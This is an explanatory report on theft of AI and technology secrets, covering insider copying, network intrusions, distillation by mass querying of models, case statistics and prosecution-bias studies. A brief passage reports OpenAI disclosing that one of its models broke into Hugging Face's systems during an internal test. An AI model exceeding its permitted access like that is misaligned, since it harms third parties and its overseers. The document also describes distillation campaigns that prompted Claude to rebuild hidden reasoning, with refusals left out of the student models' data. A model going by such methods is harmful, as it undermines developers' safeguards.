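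Li's alleged copying would look much like Ding's or Zhang's in monitoring records. The software can record that an account moved files it had permission to read to a private destination, and perhaps that the employee resigned soon afterwards, but not who will end up with the files. The signs that might distinguish a rival company's recruit from a government's are mostly in private messages, bank accounts and travel arrangements, which an employer usually has no right to search. In the Alfozan case, the messages from the Saudi royal came out only after the FBI was involved.

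To stop the copying, though, an employer doesn't need to know where the files are going. The same alert would work for either kind of thief, as long as someone acts on it before the files leave.

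## Theft from outside: network break-ins and mass querying of models

Company logs show which employee copied files, but investigators have to identify an outsider from an internet address, a piece of malicious software or a false account before they can ask whether a state was involved. Some outsiders have broken into technology companies' networks. Others, according to American companies and officials, have sent AI models millions of questions and used the answers to train rival models.

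### Google, 2009

Google detected a break-in on its corporate network in mid-December 2009 and announced it about four weeks later in *A new approach to China* (2010). The company said the attack came from China and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and attacked at least twenty other large companies. The intruders had also tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, as Villeneuve's *Google's New Approach* (2010) noted the next day. Google threatened to pull out of China over the attack, which helps explain why it went public when most of the other companies kept quiet.

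Google did not specify what the intruders had taken. In April 2010 The New York Times, citing a person with direct knowledge of the investigation, reported that the intruders had taken software from the password system that controlled access to most of Google's web services. If so, they stole source code, though it was unrelated to AI.

Google had traced the attack to China, but there was little public evidence of who did it. *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) reported that it was still unclear who was responsible. An address in China shows only where the last traceable computer was. The choice of targets is better evidence of a government's interest, because a company that wants code for a competing product has little use for a dissident's email.

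In late 2010, newspapers reported on an American diplomatic cable obtained by WikiLeaks. A Chinese contact had told the embassy in Beijing that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, directed the intrusion. That would put the case in the first grade of state link, but the claim comes from one unnamed person who may not have had first-hand knowledge. Shakarian, Shakarian and Ruef (2013) argued in *The Dragon and the Computer* that stealing intellectual property fits Chinese military thinking about cyber-warfare. Their argument makes a state role more plausible in general, but it doesn't identify who broke into Google.

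### The NSA and Huawei

American spies have taken source code too. In March 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had broken into servers at the Shenzhen headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment. According to Der Spiegel, the agency copied employees' email and the source code of some Huawei products. The reports relied on NSA documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

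The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to be able to spy through the equipment Huawei sold to other countries. The White House replied that the United States does not pass what it collects to American companies to make them more competitive. Although Huawei lost control of its code, American officials consider such spying legitimate and call it theft only when the information is passed to companies for that purpose.

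The evidence of state direction is stronger in the Huawei case than in the Google intrusion, though Huawei was not an AI company in today's sense. The NSA's own documents describe the operation, so nobody has to infer a government's role from IP addresses or targets. Comparable documents from Chinese agencies seldom become public, so it is risky to use leaks to judge which country steals more.

### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

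Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a company meeting that April but did not tell the public. The break-in became public about fifteen months later through a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article relied on two anonymous sources.

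According to those two people, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to the country's security, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another state. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement agencies.

That belief may have been right, but its basis is unclear and the public can't check it. A company can examine its own logs and the intruder's tools, but it can't intercept a foreign agency's messages or demand records from other internet companies. The FBI might have done so, but OpenAI didn't call it. The hacker got no code, but that is only partly reassuring, because researchers explain training methods to one another on an internal forum.

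The break-in started an argument among the staff about whether OpenAI took security seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a technical programme on the safety of future AI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that its real motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

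The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) includes a longer version of OpenAI's reply. The company disputed Aschenbrenner's account of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined. This doesn't really answer his complaint, because a company can respond properly to one hacker and still be badly prepared for an intelligence service.

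### Break-ins and attempts since then

OpenAI was more open about an attempt that failed. In October 2024 it announced that a suspected China-based group it called SweetSpecter had emailed staff, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed customer support, as Fortune (2024) reported. The attachments contained software that could take screenshots and send data out. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts. Like Google in 2010, OpenAI made a claim about location, and it qualified even that with "suspected".

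In June 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to exploit an outdated component in OpenAI's public user forum. They then found a mistake in the login system that the forum shared with internal tools. They alerted OpenAI about three hours after breaking into the forum, then took over an employee's account to find out how far the problem went. The account gave them access to OpenAI's private code repository (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*). OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of the warning.

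A thief could have taken the same route as these researchers. The forum was still running an old version of the faulty component, which its makers had repaired about a year earlier. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the code store held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The public learned of the break-in when Hacktron published an account, 86 days after the route was closed. It is unclear whether anyone else had found the same way in.

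In May 2026 the French AI developer Mistral confirmed a more ordinary criminal attack, which had come through a supplier's software. *Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI* (Durand, 2026) reports that hackers claimed to have five gigabytes of the company's code and asked for $25,000, while Mistral said they had reached only non-critical code repositories.

On 17 September someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that the company denied any new intrusion. The denial is believable, because *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on offer closely resembled the material from May. The demand for money points to criminals rather than spies, but a government could easily pay $25,000, and an anonymous sale leaves no public trace of the buyer.

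In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*).

Google's threat researchers warned in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code for espionage, extortion or free computing power, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). Because the motives vary, a break-in at an AI developer shouldn't be assumed to be the work of a state.

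### How distillation works

Distillation needs no break-in. Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the one they train on its answers the student. The basic method has four steps:

1. The developers write a large set of prompts in the area they care about, such as programming.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers.
3. They discard answers that are wrong or badly written.
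4. They train the student on the remaining pairs. For each prompt, training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's answer.

A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to words it did not output, which carry more information than the answer alone. An outside customer usually sees only the text, and so needs more examples. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, so that the student learns from the scores, or generate thousands of practice tasks.

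A small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports this case from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

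Distillation transfers the teacher model's behaviour, such as how it solves a certain kind of problem, lays out an answer or uses a tool, but not its weights, its source code or the methods that produced it. The student model's developers still need their own weights, chips and engineers, and the student will probably be weakest on tasks their queries didn't cover. It may not learn the teacher's safety limits, because the developers can leave refusals out of the training examples. Someone who stole the weights would get the whole model at once, including abilities they had never thought to test.

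### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which reports that three Chinese developers generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

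| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Basis for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
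| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools | Request data, network evidence, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1 percent. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what each developer gained, since 150,000 good examples of reasoning could be worth more than millions of routine coding answers.

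Each request could look ordinary on its own. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might send. Its staff became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Insider monitoring has a similar problem, because a single file transfer by an engineer usually looks like normal work.

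In its case against MiniMax, Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers rarely switch so quickly and in such a coordinated way.

Anthropic said it had identified each developer with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. But it did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check the matches. It also has a commercial interest, since these developers compete with it, and it used the same post to defend American limits on chip exports to China. Data that leads to particular employees is still more specific than anything Google published in 2010, though it would not show that a government had asked those employees to act.

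OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a US House committee, also in February 2026. In written testimony to the committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood quoted the memo as accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. The passage he quoted describes a method but gives no count of accounts or exchanges to compare with Anthropic's.

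### The American government's accusations

The White House repeated the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote to federal agencies about campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

Press accounts were unclear about who was allegedly responsible. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called the culprits both "China-backed" and "China-based". Only "China-backed" implies state support, since a company needs only an office in China to be "China-based".

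On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to CyberInsider, by the middle of 2026 Z.AI alone had extracted billions of tokens from two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

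The advisory is weaker evidence than its confident tone suggests. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies listed the models and skills that each company had copied, but they did not explain how they knew. Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but all four Claude models on the list came out after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both, but one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the stated period.

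The Moonshot list is flawed in a different way because it includes GPT-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. Training on that model's answers is hard to describe as theft.

These errors don't refute the main accusation, which agrees with Anthropic's separate findings on three of the six companies, but they are a reason to be careful with the details until the agencies show more of their evidence. Moonshot had already denied the administration's earlier claim that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and credited the model to its own innovations.

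The agencies' only claim about the Chinese state's role was that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know what companies are doing without directing, recruiting or funding them. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not tell companies to distil American models.

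Military researchers have a much clearer tie to the state. An earlier Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. In one paper, members of a Chinese army intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that this model could work inside military networks.

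In that case the researchers published under their own unit's name, so the work could be attributed to them without tracing an account. But not every paper in the review is evidence of taking something from an American company. Some describe using distillation to shrink an image-recognition model to fit on a drone, which is routine and need not involve an American model.

### Is it theft?

AI companies everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. The American objection is to distilling another company's models without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without the company's consent. The usual remedy for breaking those terms is a civil lawsuit or closing the account.

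Trade-secret law is poorly suited to mass querying, because a company can hardly claim that answers it sells to the public are secret. It has a better claim to the reasoning a model generates before it answers, which developers often hide from customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried something similar.

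The method of access could also matter in court. In civil trade-secret suits, the U.S. Code counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, but not reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. A developer that openly bought access and studied the model's answers would therefore have a reasonable defence, while one that opened thousands of accounts under false names would have a weaker one.

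American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. The Americans warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where companies had committed theft, but promised nothing specific. So the two governments disagree more about whether this is theft than about whether theft should be punished. Both governments were blunter in public. After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

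US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", CNN reported. His wording implies that some distillation does not cross that line, but he did not say where the line is. An article in Just Security argued that the companies' technical defences had not been enough, and so called for sanctions and trade restrictions that would grow harsher in stages. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat.

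Estimates of that contribution differ widely, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. The three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. A US official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work, also speaking anonymously, said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

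The quantities give some support to both views. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says the model's initial training used 14.8 trillion tokens. Even ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than a thousandth of that, so distillation can't have supplied most of the training data. But developers teach skills such as reasoning and tool use in later stages of training, with far less data, and a modest number of excellent answers can make a large difference at those stages. The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American answers. The Chinese developers are the ones who could run it, and they have little reason to publish a result that would confirm Washington's view.

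## What intelligence agencies say, and what counts of cases show

American officials describe Chinese theft of technology as one campaign run by the state. Court cases rarely prove a state's role, so officials usually support this description with totals, such as how many investigations are open or how often a new one begins. Researchers have compiled their own totals from court records and news reports. The totals differ a lot, mostly because they cover different things, such as FBI inquiries, hacking campaigns, indictments or convictions.

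### The FBI's running total

In July 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence (finding and stopping foreign spies) case about every 10 hours. Almost half of the FBI's nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases were related to China, according to the transcript, *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party* (Mead and Wray, 2020).

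Wray gave similar figures over the next three years, but they did not always count the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Almost half of nearly 5,000; a new one every 10 hours | Counterintelligence cases related to China |
| July 2020 | More than 1,000 | The part of these that concerned theft of American technology |
| April 2021 | More than 2,000; a new one every 10 hours | Investigations that tie back to the Chinese government |
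| January 2022 | More than 2,000; a new one every 12 hours | Counterintelligence cases involving China |
| 2023 | Some 2,000 | Active investigations into Chinese government efforts to steal information |

The 2021 figures come from Senate testimony reported in KION's *FBI opens a new investigation into China ‘every 10 hours’*, and the 2022 figures from a speech covered in ClearanceJobs' *The Chinese Threat Is Real* (2022). If the definitions are exact, investigations into theft roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023. But stolen "information" can include personal data as well as technology, so the two figures may not be comparable.

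One new case every 10 hours is about 880 a year. The number of open cases stayed near 2,000, so the FBI must also have been closing hundreds a year. Few of those can have led to a public charge of stealing trade secrets. The economists Fang and Li found in *Red Scare?* (2021) that prosecutors were filing only about 10 to 15 cases a year, for all countries together, under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created both trade-secret crimes.

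Despite this gap, the other suspicions may have been justified. An investigation can lead to a different charge or a private warning to a company, and agents may prefer to watch a suspected spy for years. But a count of investigations measures the FBI's suspicions and workload, and the public can't tell how often those suspicions were right.

Wray also said that economic espionage cases with a link to China had risen by about 1,300 percent in a decade. He did not give the starting number, so the rise could have been from 5 cases to 70 or from 50 to 700.

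The argument for a coordinated campaign rests on China's recruitment programs as well as on case totals. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, covers the Thousand Talents Program, China's best-known plan for recruiting experts abroad. After American investigators began examining the program, a list of its members disappeared from the internet, and the Chinese government launched a successor under another name. This is decent evidence that China still recruits experts abroad and prefers to do it quietly. ITIF also cites a 2019 newspaper report that 600 recruits worked for American companies, but that number is harder to interpret because nobody has established how many of them took anything.

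### Job offers as a way in

In 2026 official bulletins warned about foreign recruitment through job sites and advised people to vet their foreign contacts. In his 2020 speech, Wray described an earlier case in which a Chinese intelligence officer posed as a headhunter on social media and offered an American a large sum for "consulting". The work turned out to involve sensitive information that the American, a military intelligence specialist, had access to. The American reported the approach, and the FBI took over.

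An engineer cannot easily tell such an approach from a real one. Ding also dealt with a recruiter in China, but no public evidence connects that recruiter to an intelligence service.

A researcher can also help a foreign service without knowing it. In September 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that a China-linked institution had funded academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and passed the findings to Chinese intelligence, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). More than 100 researchers may have taken part unknowingly. If the account is accurate, this is a state link of the third grade, funding. However, academics publish much of their work anyway.

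The same article cites a European agency's estimate that China's main security bodies employ about 600,000 people. Those bodies include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people steal technology abroad.

Many FBI counterintelligence squads have reportedly been working at 50 to 60 percent of full staffing, though the bureau denies this. If the report is right, the number of new cases could fall even if theft does not, because there are fewer agents to open them.

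### The Nvidia reports

In late 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence had identified Alice Huang, a businesswoman, as an asset of China's Ministry of State Security while she was having an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Anonymous sources in *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a Straits Times reprint of a New York Times article, said she was in contact with a ministry officer from spring 2025 to autumn 2026.

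Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang. The Korea Daily, citing CNN, reported that US agencies disagree about whether she was a formal operative or an ordinary citizen whom the state had co-opted. Beijing calls the allegations smears, according to Tatlow's *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* (2026). Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think secrets had been compromised, and the company announced an independent investigation. Jensen Huang resigned in November but was chief executive again by the 25th, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).

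If the intelligence is accurate, the state link is stronger than in most theft cases, because it involves a named ministry and repeated contact. But nobody has publicly identified any code, design or document that she obtained. The related investigation is about whether a company she once ran helped smuggle Nvidia's chips to China, which is a matter of export law.

According to The Straits Times, advisers told President Trump about the relationship at least twice before it became public, but no official warned Jensen Huang. Huang was the person best placed to act on what the agencies knew.

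### Lists of espionage cases

The most widely used public list is the *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation. The 2022 edition lists 152 incidents, and a later edition lists 224. Both leave out smuggling of controlled goods and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property.

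Of the incidents in the later edition for which CSIS could identify the actor and purpose, 49 percent directly involved Chinese military or government employees. Private Chinese citizens accounted for 41 percent, and people who weren't Chinese for the other 10 percent. About 46 percent of the incidents were hacking. Classified by purpose, 54 percent were attempts to get commercial technology.

A state employee took part in about half of the incidents on this list. That share is much higher than in the theft cases at AI companies, and hacking probably explains much of the difference. Security companies and governments often trace intrusions to military units, whereas an engineer who copies files is usually a private person. These attributions to military units have also not necessarily been proven in court.

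The entries vary in quality. The first describes three men who formed a joint venture with a Beijing company to steal trade secrets from Lucent, an American telephone-equipment maker. According to Fang and Li, one of the three jumped bail in 2004 and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two a year later. Another concerns a paint company's technical director who planned to take secrets to a new job at the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, a Japanese brand.

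Some incidents seem to be listed twice. The same sentence about hackers taking Space Shuttle data from NASA's networks appears under both April 2005 and April 2006, and an attack on 23 gas pipeline companies appears under both June 2012 and February 2013. A few duplicates don't matter much in a list of 224, but they are a reason not to read small changes in the percentages as trends.

CSIS calls its list incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like", and warns that the growth since 2009 may be partly due to increased reporting. Reported incidents fell sharply after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial espionage by government bodies, then recovered within a year. Private thieves would have had no reason to cut back because of the agreement, so if the fall was real, the Chinese government was able to reduce some of this activity when it wanted to.

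Other lists differ in scope. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) analysed 274 cases worldwide since 2000.

### What the prosecutions contain

Court records cover less than these lists but are more reliable. The two main studies of the Economic Espionage Act both appeared in September 2021. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) used filings from the federal courts' electronic record system. Kim, a lawyer, did the research with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. Fang and Li used the same system and added cases from prosecutors' press releases. Court records seldom give a defendant's ethnicity, so Kim, Fang and Li all inferred it mainly from names.

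| | Kim | Fang and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996 to 2020 | November 1996 to June 2021 |
| Sample | 190 cases, 276 defendants | 253 cases, 419 defendants |
| Charged with economic espionage | 31 defendants | 49 defendants |
| Alleged to benefit someone in China | 46% of defendants | 44% of defendants, 36% of cases |
| Alleged to benefit someone in the US | 42% of defendants | 44% of defendants, 51% of cases |
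| Failed prosecutions, Chinese names | 25% | 30% |
| Failed prosecutions, comparison group | 11% (Western names) | 18% (all others) |

Kim counts a prosecution as failed if the defendant was not convicted, or was convicted only of an offence such as lying to investigators. Fang and Li count only dismissals and acquittals.

In both studies, nearly nine defendants in ten faced only the ordinary theft charge. About as many were accused of stealing for someone in the United States as for someone in China. The American share is clearly larger when counted by case, because the China cases tend to have more defendants.

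Very few state links have been proven. Of the 49 defendants charged with economic espionage in Fang and Li's sample, only 17 had their cases closed by June 2021. Even if all 17 had been convicted of economic espionage, they would make up about 4 percent of all defendants over a quarter of a century. Courts found them guilty on only about half of their economic espionage counts.

This total is incomplete because the court system's search by type of charge does not work for two districts, one of them in southern California, and the press releases mostly date from 2014 or later. The sample therefore probably misses Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer in southern California who, according to prosecutors, had acted on Chinese orders since at least 1979. Courts have reached a few more results since 2021, including the conviction of the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun and the failure of the espionage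 counts against Ding.

The Justice Department's own figures seem quite different. In August 2020 it said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of trade-secret cases had "at least some nexus to China". The 80 percent figure covers a small group of cases and describes allegations. "Nexus" is also loose enough that it would probably include a job offer from a Chinese company, which is only the fifth grade of state link.

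Neither study can say much about AI companies in particular. According to MIT Technology Review, technology was the most common target in Kim's sample, at 23 percent, followed by manufacturing at 21 percent. (The same article has the number of cases falling from 105 under President Obama to 52 between 2016 and 2020. Those are defendants, and the second period is less than half as long. The yearly rate rose, from about 13 to about 16.)

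### Two ways the counts mislead

Court records include only thefts that someone noticed, and many of the engineers in these cases were careless. Ding, for example, promoted his company openly. An agent trained by an intelligence service would probably avoid such mistakes, so court records may well understate how much theft states direct. Companies also keep some thefts secret, as OpenAI did in 2023.

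The other distortion comes from where investigators look. If two groups of 10,000 engineers each include ten thieves, and investigators closely examine half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will find about five thieves in the first and one in the second. Anyone reading the list of thieves found would think the first group five times as dangerous, and might assign even more investigators to it.

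The American figures fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. Between 1996 and 2008, people of Chinese descent made up 16 percent of the defendants in Kim's study, and since 2009 they have been the majority. China's industries grew enormously in that time, so theft for Chinese companies probably grew too. But the U.S. government also decided to look harder for such theft, and a count of prosecutions can't separate the two causes.

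A list compiled from public reports will also overrepresent defendants with Chinese names. According to Kim, the Justice Department issued press releases about 83 percent of the defendants with Chinese names, but only 51 percent of those with Western names.

No one can calculate how far these distortions offset each other. Some thefts go undetected, so the true total is larger than the known one by an unknown amount. The known cases are also a poor sample of the thieves, because attention is uneven.

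### Did prosecutors set a lower bar?

Fang and Li tried to avoid the problem of uneven attention with a test that economists have used on police searches. The test measures how often charges against people in each group fail, not how many people in each group prosecutors charge.

Suppose a conviction is worth 1 to a prosecutor and the burden of bringing a case is *t*, between 0 and 1. Charging a suspect who is guilty with probability *p* is worth *p* − *t* on average, so it makes sense only when *p* is greater than *t*. A prosecutor prejudiced against a group acts as if *t* were lower for its members, so the prosecutor charges them on weaker evidence and more of those cases fail.

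The standard *t* determines the weakest case a prosecutor will bring, but researchers can observe only the average case. A group with fewer overwhelming cases could therefore have a higher failure rate under the same standard. Fang and Li deal with this by assuming that potential thieves react to prosecutors. If one type of person were guilty more often than *t*, prosecutors would pursue everyone of that type, and people of that type would stop stealing. In the resulting balance, every type is guilty with probability *t*, so the average case is also the weakest one.

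That is a strong assumption, because few engineers can know how prosecutors choose their cases. Fang and Li therefore also looked at cases that seemed borderline, such as those in which only some defendants were convicted or the punishment was just probation. In that group too, defendants with Chinese names were about 12 percentage points more likely to have their charges fail, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

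Among all closed cases, charges failed against 30 of 99 defendants with Chinese names (30 percent) and 39 of 215 others (18 percent). The gap was wider after 2012. Fugitives could explain part of it, since they can't be convicted while they stay away. Of the 33 fugitives, 24 had Chinese names. If courts had convicted all 33, the failure rates would have been about 24 and 17 percent, a gap roughly half as large. But not everyone who stays abroad is guilty. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, remained in China for years after her 2008 indictment, and a jury acquitted her on every count when she stood trial.

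The test's main weakness is that it can't distinguish prejudice from prosecutors' priorities. Prosecutors who think theft for China does more harm may accept a greater risk of losing those cases, whoever the defendant is. Fang and Li acknowledge a version of this explanation, that the government may be trying to deter future thefts. China cases may also fail more often because the witnesses and documents are in China. Comparing defendants of different backgrounds in cases with the same alleged beneficiary would help, but only 17 of the 183 defendants in the China cases had Western names.

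The study also found that in the days after a case became public, the victim company's shares fell about 4 percent relative to similar companies if no defendant was Chinese, and about 2 percent if one was. Fang and Li think investors expected cases with Chinese defendants to collapse. Investors may also have thought that the company would lose fewer American sales to a Chinese copy.

The data don't support Kim's description of defendants with Asian names as more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused". Kim concedes in the study that prosecutors can lose a case against a guilty person, for instance when a judge excludes important evidence. In a chapter of *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, James Mulvenon criticises the methods of Kim's earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, and concludes that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable.

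### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage for China's benefit. In 2020 the head of its national security division told all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring such cases. In *Testimony of John C. Yang*, Yang (2026) told a House committee that there was no apparent basis for believing that every district had such cases. The number of cases brought under an order like this depends partly on the order itself.

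Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, accepts that Chinese espionage is a real threat but complains that the initiative moved away from countering it. Of 77 cases that MIT Technology Review identified in 2021, only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others accused academics of hiding from their universities, or from the agencies that funded their research, that they had Chinese posts or funding.

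Several of these prosecutions failed. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2022, a year after arresting him. Neither man was accused of stealing anything. (Two of the cases that Yang describes at most length, those of the physicist Wen Ho Lee and the hydrologist Sherry Chen, are older than the initiative.)

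Rowe, who studied the prosecutions of professors for the William & Mary Law Review, found that almost all had ended in a conviction for some crime. But prosecutors did not charge any of the professors with economic espionage. Kim's explanation is that academics make their careers by publishing, so they have few secrets to steal. Only 3 percent of the cases in Kim's sample concerned universities or government research institutions.

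Officials have consistently denied targeting people for their ethnicity. Wray said in 2020 that the threat was "not about the Chinese people" but about their government and the Communist Party. When the Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, who then ran its national security division, said he had found no prejudice in its decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a harmful impression of bias.

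That reply is less convincing because not every prosecutor was as careful. Andrew Lelling, a US attorney on the initiative's steering committee, said in 2020 that official letters about academics' links to talent plans had frightened people, and that this was good because "you want a little bit of fear out there". Yang argues that the fear drove away scientists the United States needs. He notes that new enrolment of foreign students fell for two years during the initiative, though visa rules and the pandemic could account for much of that.

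The law professor Margaret Lewis points out in a commentary on Kim's study that ethnicity and citizenship are hard to separate in this debate (Lewis, 2021, *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’*). CSIS agrees with Mulvenon that nationality helps predict espionage, because Chinese citizens are more likely to have close relatives whom the state can threaten. It adds that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. Fang and Li found that charges against Chinese American citizens failed about 13 percentage points more often than charges against other citizens. The two findings are compatible, because more cases against Chinese Americans should fail if they are rarely recruited and investigators suspect them anyway.

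Even nationality is a very weak predictor for any one person. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, compiled a database of people identified as spies between 1990 and 2019, including many who had broken arms-export rules. About 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born people in the United States was identified each year, compared with 1 in 13.1 million of the native-born. The risk at an AI company is surely much higher than in the general population. But even if it were a thousand times higher, only about 1 in 2,200 foreign-born employees would be identified as a spy each year.

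## Why company monitoring missed the thefts

Nationality is a very weak guide to any one employee, so a company has to look at what people do, and Google was recording a great deal of it. According to testimony at the Ding trial, reported by The Wire China, one of Google's logging systems, called Santa, captures about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity. Other software records about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices.

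Six million transfers a day came to fewer than 40 for each of Google's more than 160,000 employees and contractors, but no security team could read them all. At one minute each, a day's transfers would take 100,000 hours to read, or a day's work for 12,500 people. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day. If the volume was similar then and each file counted as one transfer, his uploads made up about one in 46,500 of that day's transfers.

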